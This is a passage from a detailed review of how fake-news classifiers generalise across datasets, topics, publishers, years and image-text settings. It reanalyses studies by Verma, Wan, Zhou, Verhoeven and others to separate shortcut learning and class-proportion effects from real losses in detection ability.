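Verma removed the subject tag, the agency's name and the duplicates, then trained a logistic regression on the remaining words. Its F1 was 0.9814, compared with 0.9935 when only the subject tag was excluded. The drop of 1.2 points therefore measures the effect of removing the agency's name and the duplicates.

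The remaining differences between real and fake articles are spread across the vocabulary. Deleting the 1,000 words with the largest coefficients still left an F1 of 0.926, and training on only 543 articles gave 0.933. The word "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of news agency reports, were among the strongest signs of a real article. Signs of a fake one included "video", "featured" and "getty", probably from picture captions and credits to Getty Images. These words reflect how a newsroom or website prepares its pages. Attempts to deceive might also leave traces that survive the clean-up, but ISOT can't be used to test this because it contains no false Reuters articles to compare with the true ones.

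### How much of the loss on new topics is real

Verma next used the subject tags to train and test on different topics. The real articles were political news in training and world news in the test, and the fake articles also came from different subjects. This experiment used a passive-aggressive classifier, a linear model that changes its weights only when it gets a training example wrong or nearly wrong. Its F1 fell from 0.9905 on a random split to 0.8067 on the unseen topics.

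The share of fake articles also fell, from 46.1 to 11.9 per cent, which by itself lowers F1. To allow for this, Verma calculated F1 with the best possible threshold, and again after randomly removing real articles to restore the original class proportions.

| Test | Share of fake articles | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 46.1% | 0.9905 |
| Unseen topics, original threshold | 11.9% | 0.8067 |
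| Unseen topics, best possible threshold | 11.9% | 0.8887 |
| Unseen topics, original class proportions | 46.1% | 0.9427 |

The best threshold recovers 8.2 of the 18.4 lost points, though finding it requires labels from the new topics. Restoring the class proportions recovers 13.6 points. The two gains overlap, so they can't be added.

Verma reasonably attributes most of the fall to class proportions and a badly placed threshold, but the classifier's error rates also rose. The published figures imply that it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of real articles on the random split and about 5.5 per cent on the new topics, while its recall fell from 98.8 to 95.0 per cent. If both rates had stayed the same, the smaller share of fakes would have lowered F1 only to about 0.97. The change in class proportions lowered F1 further than that because false alarms had become almost ten times as common.

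Some of those false alarms come from the threshold, so ranking measures better show how much the model's ability to separate the classes declined. ROC-AUC fell from 0.9995 to 0.9872, which means the share of fake–real pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.05 to 1.3 per cent. Average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, which Verma attributes entirely to lost discrimination. Average precision can also fall because fakes are rarer, but this probably explains little of the drop, since the score was still 0.9964 on a split by date where 11.3 per cent of the articles were fake.

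Splitting the data by date barely affected F1 either, once the class proportions were equal. A publisher's style changes little in a year or two, so testing a model on later articles from the same outlets won't show whether the model depends on that style.

DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, is more powerful than the linear model. It did better on the random split, with an F1 of 0.9993, but much worse on the new topics, where its F1 fell to 0.26 because it flagged about 77 per cent of the genuine world news as fake. The best threshold would have raised that F1 to 0.80, still below the linear model's 0.89. DistilBERT's F1 of 0.9995 on the validation articles, which came from the training topics, gave no sign of this drop.

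Verma repeated the DistilBERT experiment with five random seeds, and its average precision on the new topics was lower than the linear model's every time. But the experiment covers only one small network with one set of training settings, so it doesn't show that larger models always depend more on shortcuts. ISOT's subject tags also correlate with source section and collection date, so topic alone may not have caused the losses.

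### From news articles to political claims

A model that had learned to recognise falsehood should do better than chance on another dataset. Verma trained the logistic regression, the passive-aggressive classifier and DistilBERT on the whole cleaned ISOT dataset and tested them on 1,267 statements from LIAR. Their ROC-AUC scores were 0.54, 0.56 and 0.57, compared with 0.50 for random guessing. All three were less accurate than labelling every statement true, which would be right 56.4 per cent of the time.

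This is strong evidence against using an ISOT-trained model to check political claims. It is weaker evidence of how such a model would do on articles from other outlets, because the LIAR test changes the type of text as well as the source. LIAR statements average about 18 words, compared with 415 for ISOT articles, and a politician's sentence lacks most of the features that distinguish one newsroom's pages from another's. Verma acknowledges this. The audit also gives no score for a model trained on LIAR itself, which would show how well these statements can be classified from their wording alone.

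### Reversing a cue between training and test

In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan and colleagues controlled which cues the data contained, whereas Verma could only observe the cues already in ISOT. The team used 16 datasets to test seven detectors: BERT and DeBERTa, three models designed to resist misleading correlations, and the language models Mistral and Llama 3, which they prompted without labelled examples. For BERT and DeBERTa, they left the pretrained network unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output.

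The first set of experiments used cues already in the datasets: sentiment, subjective or neutral style, topic, and perplexity (how unpredictable a language model finds the text). For sentiment, Wan and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the items into positive, neutral and negative. They dropped the neutral ones and divided the rest so that the link between sentiment and label in training was reversed in the test. For example, false posts might be negative and true posts positive in training, with the reverse in the test. For comparison, they also trained each detector on a random sample of the same size.

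On PHEME, the set of Twitter rumours, DeBERTa's accuracy was 89.7 per cent after training on the random sample and 31.0 per cent after training on the reversed cue. The test set had only 29 posts, so these figures represent 26 and 9 correct answers, and each is the best of five runs. The effect varied a lot between datasets. On one collection of news articles, reversing sentiment made no difference, and on GossipCop DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 57.1 per cent.

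Sentiment may not be responsible for the whole drop on PHEME. The collection has 295 negative posts and 111 positive ones. Unless the researchers evened out these numbers, the class that is negative in training will be the majority there and the minority in the test. A classifier can then lose accuracy because it learned to expect the wrong class, even if it ignores sentiment. The same problem probably explains why DeBERTa scored 97.8 per cent in the style comparison on another dataset, where detectors ordinarily do little better than guess. If nearly all the test items belong to one class, a model can reach such a score by always predicting that class.

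The second set of experiments avoids this problem because Wan and colleagues added the cues themselves. They had Llama 3 rewrite both true and false items in several ways, such as paraphrasing them, changing their tone or using simpler words. Any item could then have either version of a cue without changing the class proportions. For training, they rewrote true items one way and false items another, and for the test they swapped the two kinds of rewriting.

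| Rewriting that went with the label | DeBERTa | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original texts, ordinary test) | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| General rewriting | 11.2% | 54.8% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 19.2% | 52.6% |
| Formal or informal tone | 6.7% | 56.4% |
| Simple or complex words | 6.4% | 56.9% |
| Male or female author | 74.0% | 53.6% |

These are averages over all 16 datasets. The last cue did little harm because Llama 3 hardly changed the text when told to write as a man or a woman, and human judges could not tell the versions apart.

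DeBERTa's accuracy changed only slightly when the kind of rewriting had no connection with the label, so the rewriting itself did not cause its poor results. However, one of the three instructions for the general rewriting asked Llama 3 to turn a sentence into a news item, and Wan and colleagues note that this added many invented details. Some "true" items may therefore have become partly false. The changes of tone and word choice were more faithful to the originals and led to even lower scores.

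A two-class detector that guesses is right about half the time, but a reversed cue can push its accuracy far below that. A detector that always follows the cue will get every test item wrong. Suppose that it follows the cue on a share w of the items and judges the others with its usual accuracy a. Its accuracy in the reversed test is then

(1 − w)a

For DeBERTa with general rewriting, a is 0.802 and the result is 0.112, so w is about 0.86. If the cue had no connection with truth in real use, it would be right half the time by chance, and the same model's accuracy would be 0.112 + 0.86/2, or about 54 per cent, which is still close to useless but far above 11 per cent. The scores in the table are worst cases that show how strongly a detector can depend on a cue. They don't predict its accuracy on a platform, where a cue rarely predicts the label perfectly or reverses completely.

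On AntiVax, a set of tweets about vaccines, Wan and colleagues also varied the share of training tweets that had the same pairing of cue and label as the test set. DeBERTa's accuracy rose steeply with that share and came close to 100 per cent when all the training tweets had the same pairing. A detector can therefore score highly by relying on a cue. Training DeBERTa on misinformation labels that correlated with sentiment also made it up to 26.7 per cent more accurate at classifying sentiment in two other datasets, without any training on sentiment labels.

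Llama 3's accuracy fell by only four percentage points with general rewriting, but the comparison with DeBERTa is not a fair test of resistance to shortcuts. Llama 3 was not trained on these datasets, so it had no opportunity to learn the false connection. Its accuracy also started at 58.8 per cent, not far above guessing, so it had much less room to fall.

### Statements that differ only in the facts

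Wan and colleagues also built two datasets in which writing style should not help a classifier. For NQ-Misinfo, they took questions with known answers from Natural Questions, a question-answering dataset, and had Llama 3 generate a plausible wrong answer to each. They then used fixed rules to turn each question into two statements, one with the right answer and one with the wrong answer, and used another model to correct the grammar. One true statement is "The last time anyone was on the moon was in December 1972." A false version would have the same form but a different date. They built Streaming-Misinfo the same way from a second question-answering dataset.

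The detectors did only slightly better than guessing on both, as critics of the classifiers would expect. Builders can reasonably object that nobody wrote these statements to deceive readers, so the statements lack the sensational headlines and emotional language that builders hope to detect. A low score shows that the detectors lack factual knowledge, but style may still be useful for judging articles written to mislead.

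Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) had made a similar point with news articles in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*. Stylometry uses measurable features of style to identify a text's author or some other property of the text. The researchers gave CNN articles and questions about them to Grover, a language model trained on news, which generated short answers. Annotators then marked the answers true or false. The true and false answers therefore came from the same model, whereas in most datasets true and false texts have different authors.

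Detectors built on Grover were better at recognising machine-written text than at telling true from false. After training on examples of these answers, one detector told true from false with 71 per cent accuracy, partly because false answers tended to be longer. On answers of up to ten words, accuracy was 62 per cent. The same kind of detector told Grover's answers from human-written ones with 83 per cent accuracy. In another test, it recognised articles ending in a single machine-written sentence 95 per cent of the time.

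Schuster and colleagues also reversed statements in *New York Times* articles by adding or deleting words such as "not". The detector's accuracy was 53 per cent with two changes per article and 65 per cent with ten. Some of these changes may not have made an article false, because only 60 per cent of the negations added to the altered articles that human judges had accepted as real changed the meaning.

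Outside evidence seemed to help more than style. On the CNN material, a volunteer who could consult other sources reached an F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.68 for one who could not, though two people are too few to measure the benefit reliably. Schuster and colleagues accept earlier findings that people write differently when they lie, but argue that a language model's style stays the same whether its output is true or false. Their result is therefore a poor guide to falsehoods that people write without a language model, but it matters more as honest and dishonest writers both come to use them.

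### New publishers and arbitrary labels

Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of publishers directly. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on the headlines and text of articles from NELA's 2018 collection, with equal numbers from reliable and unreliable sites. It was 96.9 per cent accurate on a random split. When the test articles came from sites absent from the training data, its accuracy averaged 80.4 per cent over five splits, ranging from less than 60 to over 90 per cent.

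Zhou and colleagues then shuffled the labels among the sites, so that the labels no longer reflected reliability. RoBERTa still reached 95.0 per cent on a random split. It must have learned to recognise which site each article came from, or at least which group of similar sites. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models trained on the real labels also memorise the sites. The experiment shows that RoBERTa can reach a high score this way, but it doesn't show that RoBERTa ignores reliability when the labels contain information about it.

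Other figures from the same study suggest that the real labels contain something more general. When RoBERTa was given only headlines, it reached 85.2 per cent with the real labels and 74.4 per cent with the shuffled ones. If it only memorised sites, the two tasks should be about equally hard. The 80.4 per cent on unseen sites is also well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Unreliable sites seem to have something in common, perhaps a way of writing, a choice of topics or both.

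Not every site shares the features common to others with its label. Zhou and colleagues compared the test sites with the training sites, using RoBERTa's numerical representations of their articles. Compared with the sites RoBERTa classified worst, those it classified best were much closer to training sites with the same label, relative to those with the opposite label. Its performance also varied by topic, with words from sports headlines common among its correct classifications and words from political headlines common among its mistakes.

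### When source and style are legitimate evidence

Builders can argue that classifiers should not have to ignore a story's source. A reader who doubts a story because it appeared on a known hoax site is reasoning well, and a classifier that uses the same evidence may still be useful. Whether this argument holds depends on how the classifier's verdict will be used.

In an invented example, a platform receives 5,000 articles from unreliable outlets, 30 per cent of them false, and 5,000 from reliable outlets, 2 per cent of them false. A classifier that recognises the outlets perfectly flags all 5,000 articles from the unreliable ones. It catches 1,500 of the 1,600 false articles, a recall of 94 per cent, but its precision is only 30 per cent. The flags would be a good way to choose which articles fact-checkers read first, but deleting the flagged articles would be a mistake because 70 per cent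 of them are true. A test with publisher-level labels would not reveal this problem, because the classifier would get a perfect score.

In Zhou and colleagues' data, every article from the *Daily Mail* counted as unreliable because the outlet had a low rating for factual reporting. They give the example of an accurate *Daily Mail* article reporting that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. It closely resembled coverage of the lawsuit by outlets with high ratings. A classifier can't use the source to tell this article from a false one on the same site.

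The reply is more convincing when the aim is to judge whole outlets. Zhou and colleagues used RoBERTa to classify every article from each unseen site, then gave the site the majority label. This label was correct for 85 per cent of sites on average, compared with 69 per cent for always choosing the more common class. But accuracy was lower for sites with fewer than 100 articles, so the method may work less well on new sites, which have published little.

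Style must also remain associated with falsehood after training. That is plausible if sensational writing attracts the readers that writers of false stories want, as Horne and Adalı suggest. It is much less plausible for picture credits and agency datelines, which a site can easily copy or remove. Developers who rely on this defence should therefore be able to name the features their classifier uses and explain why false stories would keep them.

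### Comparing true and false stories from the same outlet

Most of these studies can't establish whether a classifier detects falsehood or recognises publishers. When a classifier succeeds, it could be doing either. When it fails, the researchers have often changed the kind of text as well, which may explain the failure. Verma proposes datasets in which the same publisher has both true and false articles, for example matched by topic, so that neither the publisher nor the topic reveals the label.

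Verma suggests using retracted or corrected articles as examples of false ones. These would be easy to find, but many would contain honest mistakes, which a theory about the language of deception does not cover. Stories that a reporter or website is known to have invented would be a better test of the builders' claim. Researchers would have to collect each story as it first appeared, because a correction notice would reveal which stories were false.

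The test could simply check, for each pair, whether the classifier gives the false story a higher score than the true one, which requires no threshold. Guessing would be right for half of the pairs on average, and with 400 independent pairs it would score between about 45 and 55 per cent in 95 of 100 such tests. A classifier that scored 70 per cent on outlets absent from its training data would be detecting something in the text that is associated with falsehood and not just with the publisher. If it scored close to 50 per cent on this test but still separated outlets well, it would be detecting publishers, and its makers should describe and use it as a publisher detector.

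Verma also suggests testing ISOT-trained models on NELA, which, like ISOT, contains full articles rather than short claims like LIAR's. That would show whether the models failed on LIAR because of the length and type of text. But it couldn't show that a model detects falsehood, because NELA's labels are also ratings of publishers.

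## How much performance is lost on new datasets, periods, topics and publishers

A classifier that has learned to recognise publishers should do worse when the publishers change. Researchers have measured losses of this kind since at least 2019, when Janicka, Pszona and Wawer trained models on four English-language collections for *Cross-Domain Failures of Fake News Detection*. Performance fell by about 20 per cent when a model was tested on a different collection, and the features that best identified fake texts differed between collections. Janicka and colleagues suggest that accuracies of up to 90 per cent in earlier work may be partly due to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training data that don't hold elsewhere.

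Several later studies found larger losses. The studies changed different things between training and testing, so losses of the same size may have different causes.

### Different datasets on the same topic

A new dataset often covers a new topic, which alone could explain a loss in performance. To rule this out, Hoy and Koulouri (2022), in *Exploring the Generalisability of Fake News Detection Models*, used four collections of political news from around the time of the 2016 American election: ISOT, two from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle, and a 422-article version of FakeNewsNet. They combined five ways of turning text into numbers with six learning algorithms, trained all 30 combinations on each collection, and tested them on the other three.

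| Training dataset | Average accuracy on the same dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| ISOT | 95% | 52% |
| Kaggle "Fake or Real" | 86% | 52% |
| Kaggle "Fake News" competition | 90% | 36% |
| FakeNewsNet | 54% | 54% |

The models trained on FakeNewsNet lost no accuracy only because they had learned almost nothing in training. The 36 per cent is more puzzling, because all four datasets have roughly equal numbers of real and fake articles, so guessing would be right about half the time. Hoy and Koulouri looked for the words that most influenced a logistic regression. They found that "Hillary", "2016" and "October" pushed the model towards "fake" when it was trained on "Fake or Real", but towards "real" when it was trained on the competition dataset. A model that relies on such words will do worse than guessing wherever the association is reversed.

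A simpler explanation is that the competition dataset's labels were swapped. The words that pushed the model towards "fake" included "Mr", "Ms" and "York", which look like traces of the *New York Times*, although "Breitbart" was on the same list. If the labels were swapped, the 36 per cent becomes 64 per cent, and the election words are linked to the same label in both Kaggle datasets. The averages for ISOT and "Fake or Real" would also change, because each includes a test on the competition dataset. A fall from 90 to 64 per cent is still large, but it would no longer suggest that models learn opposite patterns from these datasets.

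### Twelve methods on ten datasets

Dell’Oglio and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing twelve methods on ten datasets in a preprint published in March 2026. The datasets contain between 326 and 44,271 items each and cover American politics, celebrity gossip, Islamic issues, the war in Syria, COVID-19 and the Notre-Dame fire. The methods are three word-counting models, three older neural networks, the encoders BERT and DeBERTa, a mixture of experts called MERMAID, and three prompted language models.

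They tested the methods in four settings. The first was the usual in-domain test. For the second, they trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the other nine, which gives 90 scores per trained model. For the third, they trained each model on a mixture of 2,000 items, 100 fake and 100 real from every dataset, and tested it on the remaining items. The fourth was a leave-one-dataset-out test. These are the median F1 scores for the first three settings:

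| Model | In-domain | Cross-dataset | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.865 | 0.535 | 0.85 |
| BERT | 0.805 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression | 0.765 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Support vector machine | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.695 | 0.515 | 0.60 |
| BiLSTM (recurrent network) | 0.605 | 0.505 | 0.54 |
| CNN-BERT (convolutional network on BERT vectors) | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
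| CNN (convolutional network) | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The models differ by up to 30 points in-domain but by less than four on other datasets, where all of them score close to the 0.5 that random guessing would give on balanced data. DeBERTa's advantage over logistic regression shrinks from 10 points to 1.5. Models that score higher in-domain lose more only because they start higher, so the size of the drop is a poor way to compare models. Prompted language models, which were not trained on these datasets, did not show the same pattern. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a median of 0.77 in both evaluations.

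Some models transferred well, which the medians don't show. DeBERTa trained on a celebrity gossip dataset of 500 articles averaged 0.68 on the other five general datasets, the best result for any trained model. Trained on ISOT, which has almost 90 times as many articles, DeBERTa averaged only 0.47 on the same kind of test. Hoy and Koulouri attribute poor transfer partly to small datasets, but adding more articles like ISOT's evidently doesn't help.

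Training on a mix of the datasets recovered nearly all of the loss. With 200 training items from each dataset, DeBERTa scored 0.98 on ISOT and 0.94 on the dataset about Islamic issues, both within three points of its in-domain scores. It scored lower, at 0.73, on a pooled test with 40 items from each dataset. These results may mean that a platform could handle a new topic by labeling a few hundred items. But critics can argue that a model which needs so few examples is probably picking up the obvious quirks of each dataset, and the scores alone can't rule that out.

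The preprint's table of leave-one-dataset-out results probably contains a copying error. BERT has the same score as logistic regression on all ten datasets, and the support vector machine has the same score as the BiLSTM. Such different models are very unlikely to match to two decimals every time. These rows need checking against the version in the journal *Information Sciences* before anyone relies on them.

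DeBERTa's row, which has no duplicate, shows a median of 0.60, a little above the 0.535 the model reached after training on a single dataset. MERMAID's median was 0.645. DeBERTa scored 0.83 on ISOT but only 0.44 on the dataset about Islamic issues, where its in-domain score was 0.97. The extra datasets may have helped so little because Dell'Oglio and colleagues did not balance their sizes. Whenever ISOT was one of the nine training datasets, it supplied more than 60 per cent of the items.

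In another comparison, an older model, AdaBoost, seemed to lose less performance than most fine-tuned networks, but this may be mostly because it usually answered "true". *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors* tested twelve models on five datasets, using only titles or single statements. Most fine-tuned networks had F1 scores near 0.5 on datasets they had not been trained on, while AdaBoost, which combines 50 one-question decision trees, scored at least 0.748 on FakeNewsNet and on a COVID-19 dataset. However, true items make up 75 per cent of the first and 66 per cent of the second. If F1 refers to the true items, as the paper's discussion implies, a program that always answers "true" would score 0.86 and 0.80. AdaBoost's trees checked for 50 words, and no more than about a quarter of the titles contained any of them, so it must have given the same default answer to all the others.

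### What changes along with the dataset

Topic, medium, source, period and labelling rules all change together in Dell'Oglio and colleagues' tests, so the losses can't be attributed to any one of them.

Labelling rules could matter a lot in some pairs of datasets. FakeVsSatire counts satire as real, and 203 of its 486 articles (42 per cent) are satire. A model that had learned to treat satire as false would be marked wrong on all of them. But satire can't explain most of the losses, since the team reached the same overall conclusions when it repeated one of its analyses without the datasets that include satire.

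LIAR causes a different problem, because training on plainly invented stories doesn't teach a model to separate "barely true" from "half true". DeBERTa scored only 0.45 on LIAR in the leave-one-dataset-out test, but its in-domain score was only 0.63, so different labelling rules aren't the only difficulty.

Dell'Oglio and colleagues also argue that a change of genre, for example from full articles to short posts, is an independent and substantial cause of failure. Their results don't support this well. According to its caption, their table lists the dataset each model was trained on and gives its average score on other datasets of each genre, but some of the discussion treats the listed dataset as the test set. If the caption is right, DeBERTa models trained on articles average 0.57 on other articles and 0.53 on shorter or mixed texts. Those trained on shorter or mixed texts average 0.52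 on their own genre and about 0.55 on articles. Logistic regression models trained on either genre do slightly better on the other one. Matching the genre therefore changes the average score by a few points at most, and sometimes lowers it.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out which changes matter, researchers have to vary one while holding the others steady. Verhoeven and colleagues tried this in a July 2026 *Computational Linguistics* paper, using misinfo-general, their collection of articles labelled by publisher. For most of their splits, they trained and tested a separate model on each year's articles and averaged the results.

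The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC), where 0 is chance level. The in-domain column gives the score on held-out articles of the kind used for training.

| What is new | Test articles | MCC in-domain | MCC on new articles | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random sample | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Year | Other years, familiar publishers only | 0.46 | 0.33 | −0.13 |
| Event | Articles with COVID-19 keywords | 0.43 | 0.46 | +0.03 |
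| Topic | The smallest of ten topic groups | 0.46 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| Publisher | The publishers with the fewest articles | 0.48 | 0.37 | −0.10 |
| Political side | Left-leaning outlets | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Political side | Right-leaning outlets | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |
| Type of misinformation | Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 | −0.01 |
| Type of misinformation | "Questionable sources" | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |

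The model, a DeBERTa network with most of its weights frozen, performed poorly even on familiar material, missing many unreliable articles and scoring an F1 of 0.57 for that class. Llama 3, prompted without examples, reached an MCC of only 0.25. Zhou and colleagues' accuracies on NELA's 2018 collection (96.9 per cent on a random split and 80.4 per cent on unseen sites) correspond to MCCs of about 0.94 and 0.61, assuming the two classes are the same size and have equal error rates. Their classifier lost three times as much on new publishers as Verhoeven and colleagues' did, but still scored higher on them. The two studies cleaned and selected their articles differently, so the comparison isn't fair, but it is another reason to consider a classifier's score on new data as well as how much its performance dropped.

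COVID-19 caused no loss of performance, which is surprising because it brought so many new words into the news. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had written about earlier events. The test is also fairly easy, because some training articles come from the same years as the test articles, and the keywords include ordinary words such as "mask", so some test articles probably have little to do with the pandemic. The result shows that new vocabulary need not reduce performance when the publishers are familiar, but we can't tell from it how well a classifier trained in 2019 would have performed in the spring of 2020.

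New topics and new publishers both caused moderate losses. For 2020, for example, the held-out topic groups were armed conflict, crime and justice, local politics and the Biden administration. Large publishers contribute most of the articles in both splits, which can hide failures on small ones, so Verhoeven and colleagues also calculated accuracy for each publisher. Each tenfold increase in a publisher's training articles multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by 1.91, so the odds were about 3.6 times as high (1.91²) for a publisher with 1,000 training articles as for one with ten.

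Accuracy also varied widely between kinds of publisher. The model classified 93 per cent of articles correctly for a typical reliable outlet in the political centre and 79 per cent for a reliable one on the right. For a typical right-leaning "questionable source", it flagged only 31 per cent of articles as unreliable.

Performance fell most when a political side or a type of unreliable source was left out of the training data. A model trained without right-leaning outlets was hardly better than chance on them. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reliability is harder to judge in right-leaning articles. They also warn that the classifiers discriminate politically, because even a model trained on all sides flags reliable right-leaning outlets as unreliable more often than other reliable outlets.

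Part of the loss probably has a less interesting cause. Verhoeven and colleagues describe the class proportions as roughly the same in every split, but the scores suggest otherwise. In the training setting without right-leaning outlets, the in-domain F1 was 0.95 for reliable articles and 0.58 for unreliable ones. Let e be the share of articles the model gets wrong, t the share it correctly calls unreliable and n the share it correctly calls reliable. Then

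F1 (unreliable) = 2t/(2t + e) and F1 (reliable) = 2n/(2n + e)

Since t + n + e = 1, the two scores give an e of about 0.09 and a t of about 0.06. Unreliable articles can therefore make up at most t + e, or roughly 15 per cent of the total, compared with about 29 per cent in the whole 2020 collection. This is approximate because the published scores are averages over several years, but the same limit applies to the split that leaves out "questionable sources". In the two splits with the largest losses, unreliable articles were rare in the model's training data, so it would tend to label too few articles unreliable in a test set where they were common. A new threshold might recover some of that loss.

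Verhoeven and colleagues also repeated the publisher test with only the most prolific publisher of each type in the training set, and the performance loss on new publishers grew from 0.10 to about 0.5. The training set shrank to 28 per cent of its original size but still had hundreds of thousands of articles, so the larger loss is more likely due to the lack of variety than to having less data. This is consistent with the poor transfer of classifiers trained on ISOT, where every real article comes from Reuters.

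### What publisher-level labels can and cannot show

Every score on misinfo-general measures agreement with ratings of publishers. Verhoeven and colleagues assume that a change which makes a model worse at predicting these ratings would also make it worse at detecting false articles. If so, researchers can use the scores to rank the changes by how much they hurt performance, but not to estimate the accuracy a platform should expect.

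The two tasks can be far apart. Take again the invented platform with 5,000 articles from unreliable outlets (30 per cent of them false) and 5,000 from reliable ones (2 per cent false). A perfect detector of false articles flags 1,500 of the first group and 100 of the second. Scored against the publishers' ratings, it has 3,500 apparent misses and 100 apparent false alarms, and its MCC is

(1,500 × 4,900 − 100 × 3,500) / √(1,600 × 5,000 × 5,000 × 8,400) ≈ 0.38

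This is lower than the frozen DeBERTa model's 0.46. If the share of false articles at the unreliable outlets drops to 15 per cent in the next test, the same perfect detector's MCC falls to 0.23. This apparent loss of 0.15 is larger than the real model's loss on new years, topics or publishers, although the detector is still perfect. A low score on new outlets may therefore mean that those outlets publish a different share of false articles.

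Verhoeven and colleagues checked whether their model simply recognises publishers. They masked outlets' references to themselves, then trained the model to name each article's publisher. It reached an MCC of only 0.18 and succeeded mainly with the most prolific publishers, so they conclude that recognition can't fully explain the reliability scores. But naming one publisher out of hundreds is much harder than putting an article into one of two groups. A model that confuses two tabloids with each other may still put both in the same group. Zhou and colleagues' test with shuffled labels is a better check because it kept two groups, and their classifier passed it easily on a random split. Nobody appears to have repeated that test on misinfo-general's cleaned articles.

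### Whether classifiers decay with time

Several studies have found that classifiers perform worse on later news. According to Verhoeven and colleagues, Horne, Nørregaard and Adalı (2020) saw performance fall quickly on future events, and Bozarth and Budak confirmed this and found a similar effect when the domain changed. *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models* (Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues, 2022) found that models that judge rumours on social media did much worse on other datasets and periods than their results within one dataset suggested.

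The year-by-year scores on misinfo-general look much less alarming. These are the MCCs of models trained on four of the six years:

| Trained on | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 2019 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 2020 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 2022 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

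The model trained on articles from 2018 lost five points by 2022, and the one trained on articles from 2020 lost two. Excluding tests on 2017, these four models lost about 0.03 on average when tested on another year. The loss for the time split as a whole was much larger, at 0.13, perhaps because the two calculations cover different articles.

Verhoeven and colleagues explain the small losses by arguing that publishers' styles are stable. If this is right, classifiers should lose little on later articles from the same publishers and more on new publishers from the same period. The results on nearby years and on new publishers match this prediction. So does the audit of ISOT, in which a split by date barely mattered once the class proportions were equal. The results for social media rumours are also consistent with the explanation, since rumours have no fixed set of publishers whose style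 could carry over from one event to the next.

Publisher overlap doesn't explain all the scores in the table. Verhoeven and colleagues note that scores tend to follow the overlap between years (the publishers present in both years as a share of those present in either). Yet the model trained on 2020 scored 0.47 on both 2019 and 2021, although their overlaps with 2020 are 0.52 and 0.86. The poor scores on 2017 are also hard to explain by overlap alone. The model trained on 2018 reached only 0.29 on 2017, while the one trained on 2022 reached 0.38 on 2018, even though the 2018 and 2017 collections overlap more (0.43) than the 2022 and 2018 collections (0.32). Something about the 2017 collection itself may be responsible, since it is far smaller than the later ones and the way the articles were gathered changed over the years.

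Stable publishers are therefore a good explanation for the small losses between nearby years, but that doesn't mean the earlier studies were wrong. A classifier that relies on names and subjects could lose performance quickly even on familiar sites. New sites also appear over time, and the time split deliberately excludes them. A platform that retrains its classifier every year would probably have more trouble with new sites than with the age of its training data.

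### Images and other languages

Classifiers that use images as well as text also lose performance on new datasets. In *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (September 2026), Sharma and Patil built 225 systems by combining five image encoders, five text encoders, three ways of merging the two and three simple classifiers. They trained each system on each of three image-and-text datasets in turn (MMFakeBench, MiRAGeNews and VLDBench) and tested it on the other two, for a total of 1,350 transfer tests. Their main measure was macro-precision, which is precision averaged over the two classes.

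| Trained on | Tested on | Macro-precision | Loss compared with training on the test dataset | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | MiRAGeNews | 63.3% | 25.1 points | 0.68 |
| MMFakeBench | VLDBench | 54.5% | 8.3 points | 0.57 |
| MiRAGeNews | MMFakeBench | 62.6% | 10.6 points | 0.69 |
| MiRAGeNews | VLDBench | 49.3% | 13.6 points | 0.49 |
| VLDBench | MMFakeBench | 52.6% | 20.5 points | 0.55 |
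| VLDBench | MiRAGeNews | 52.0% | 36.3 points | 0.53 |

The smallest loss was only 8.3 points because even systems trained on VLDBench itself averaged just 62.8 per cent. The score after that loss, 54.5 per cent, is not much better than guessing. The ROC-AUC scores are more informative. Four of the six are between 0.49 and 0.57, so the systems had largely lost the ability to rank false items above true ones, and changing the threshold could not fix that.

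MiRAGeNews was built around AI-generated news, while VLDBench covers disinformation in articles and their pictures. Removing the image at test time lowered macro-precision by almost 22 points for systems trained and tested on MiRAGeNews, compared with 9 on VLDBench. Systems trained on MiRAGeNews may therefore have learned to spot generated pictures, which would help little on a dataset where false articles have ordinary photographs. Sharma and Patil kept all the encoders frozen, so the performance losses they measured may not apply to systems in which the whole network is trained.

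There is less evidence about other languages. Verhoeven and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which performance fell on unseen cultures or languages, but misinfo-general contains only English articles, most of them American, so it can't be used to measure the effect. They regard its political splits as a weak substitute for cultural differences, since outlets on the left and right differ in their norms and values, and take the heavy losses on those splits as a bad sign for transfer between cultures.

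### What would separate the causes

Without collecting new data, researchers who report a cross-dataset F1 could add ROC-AUC, and recalculate F1 after restoring the original class proportions and again with the best threshold for the new data. Verma's audit of ISOT did this for one dataset, and most of the apparent loss on new topics disappeared. Repeating it on Dell'Oglio and colleagues' 90 train–test pairs would show whether that is typical. A median ROC-AUC of 0.8 would mean that the trained models can still separate much of the misinformation from other content but use the wrong threshold. A median near 0.5, as in most of the tests with images, would mean that what they learned doesn't carry over to the new data.

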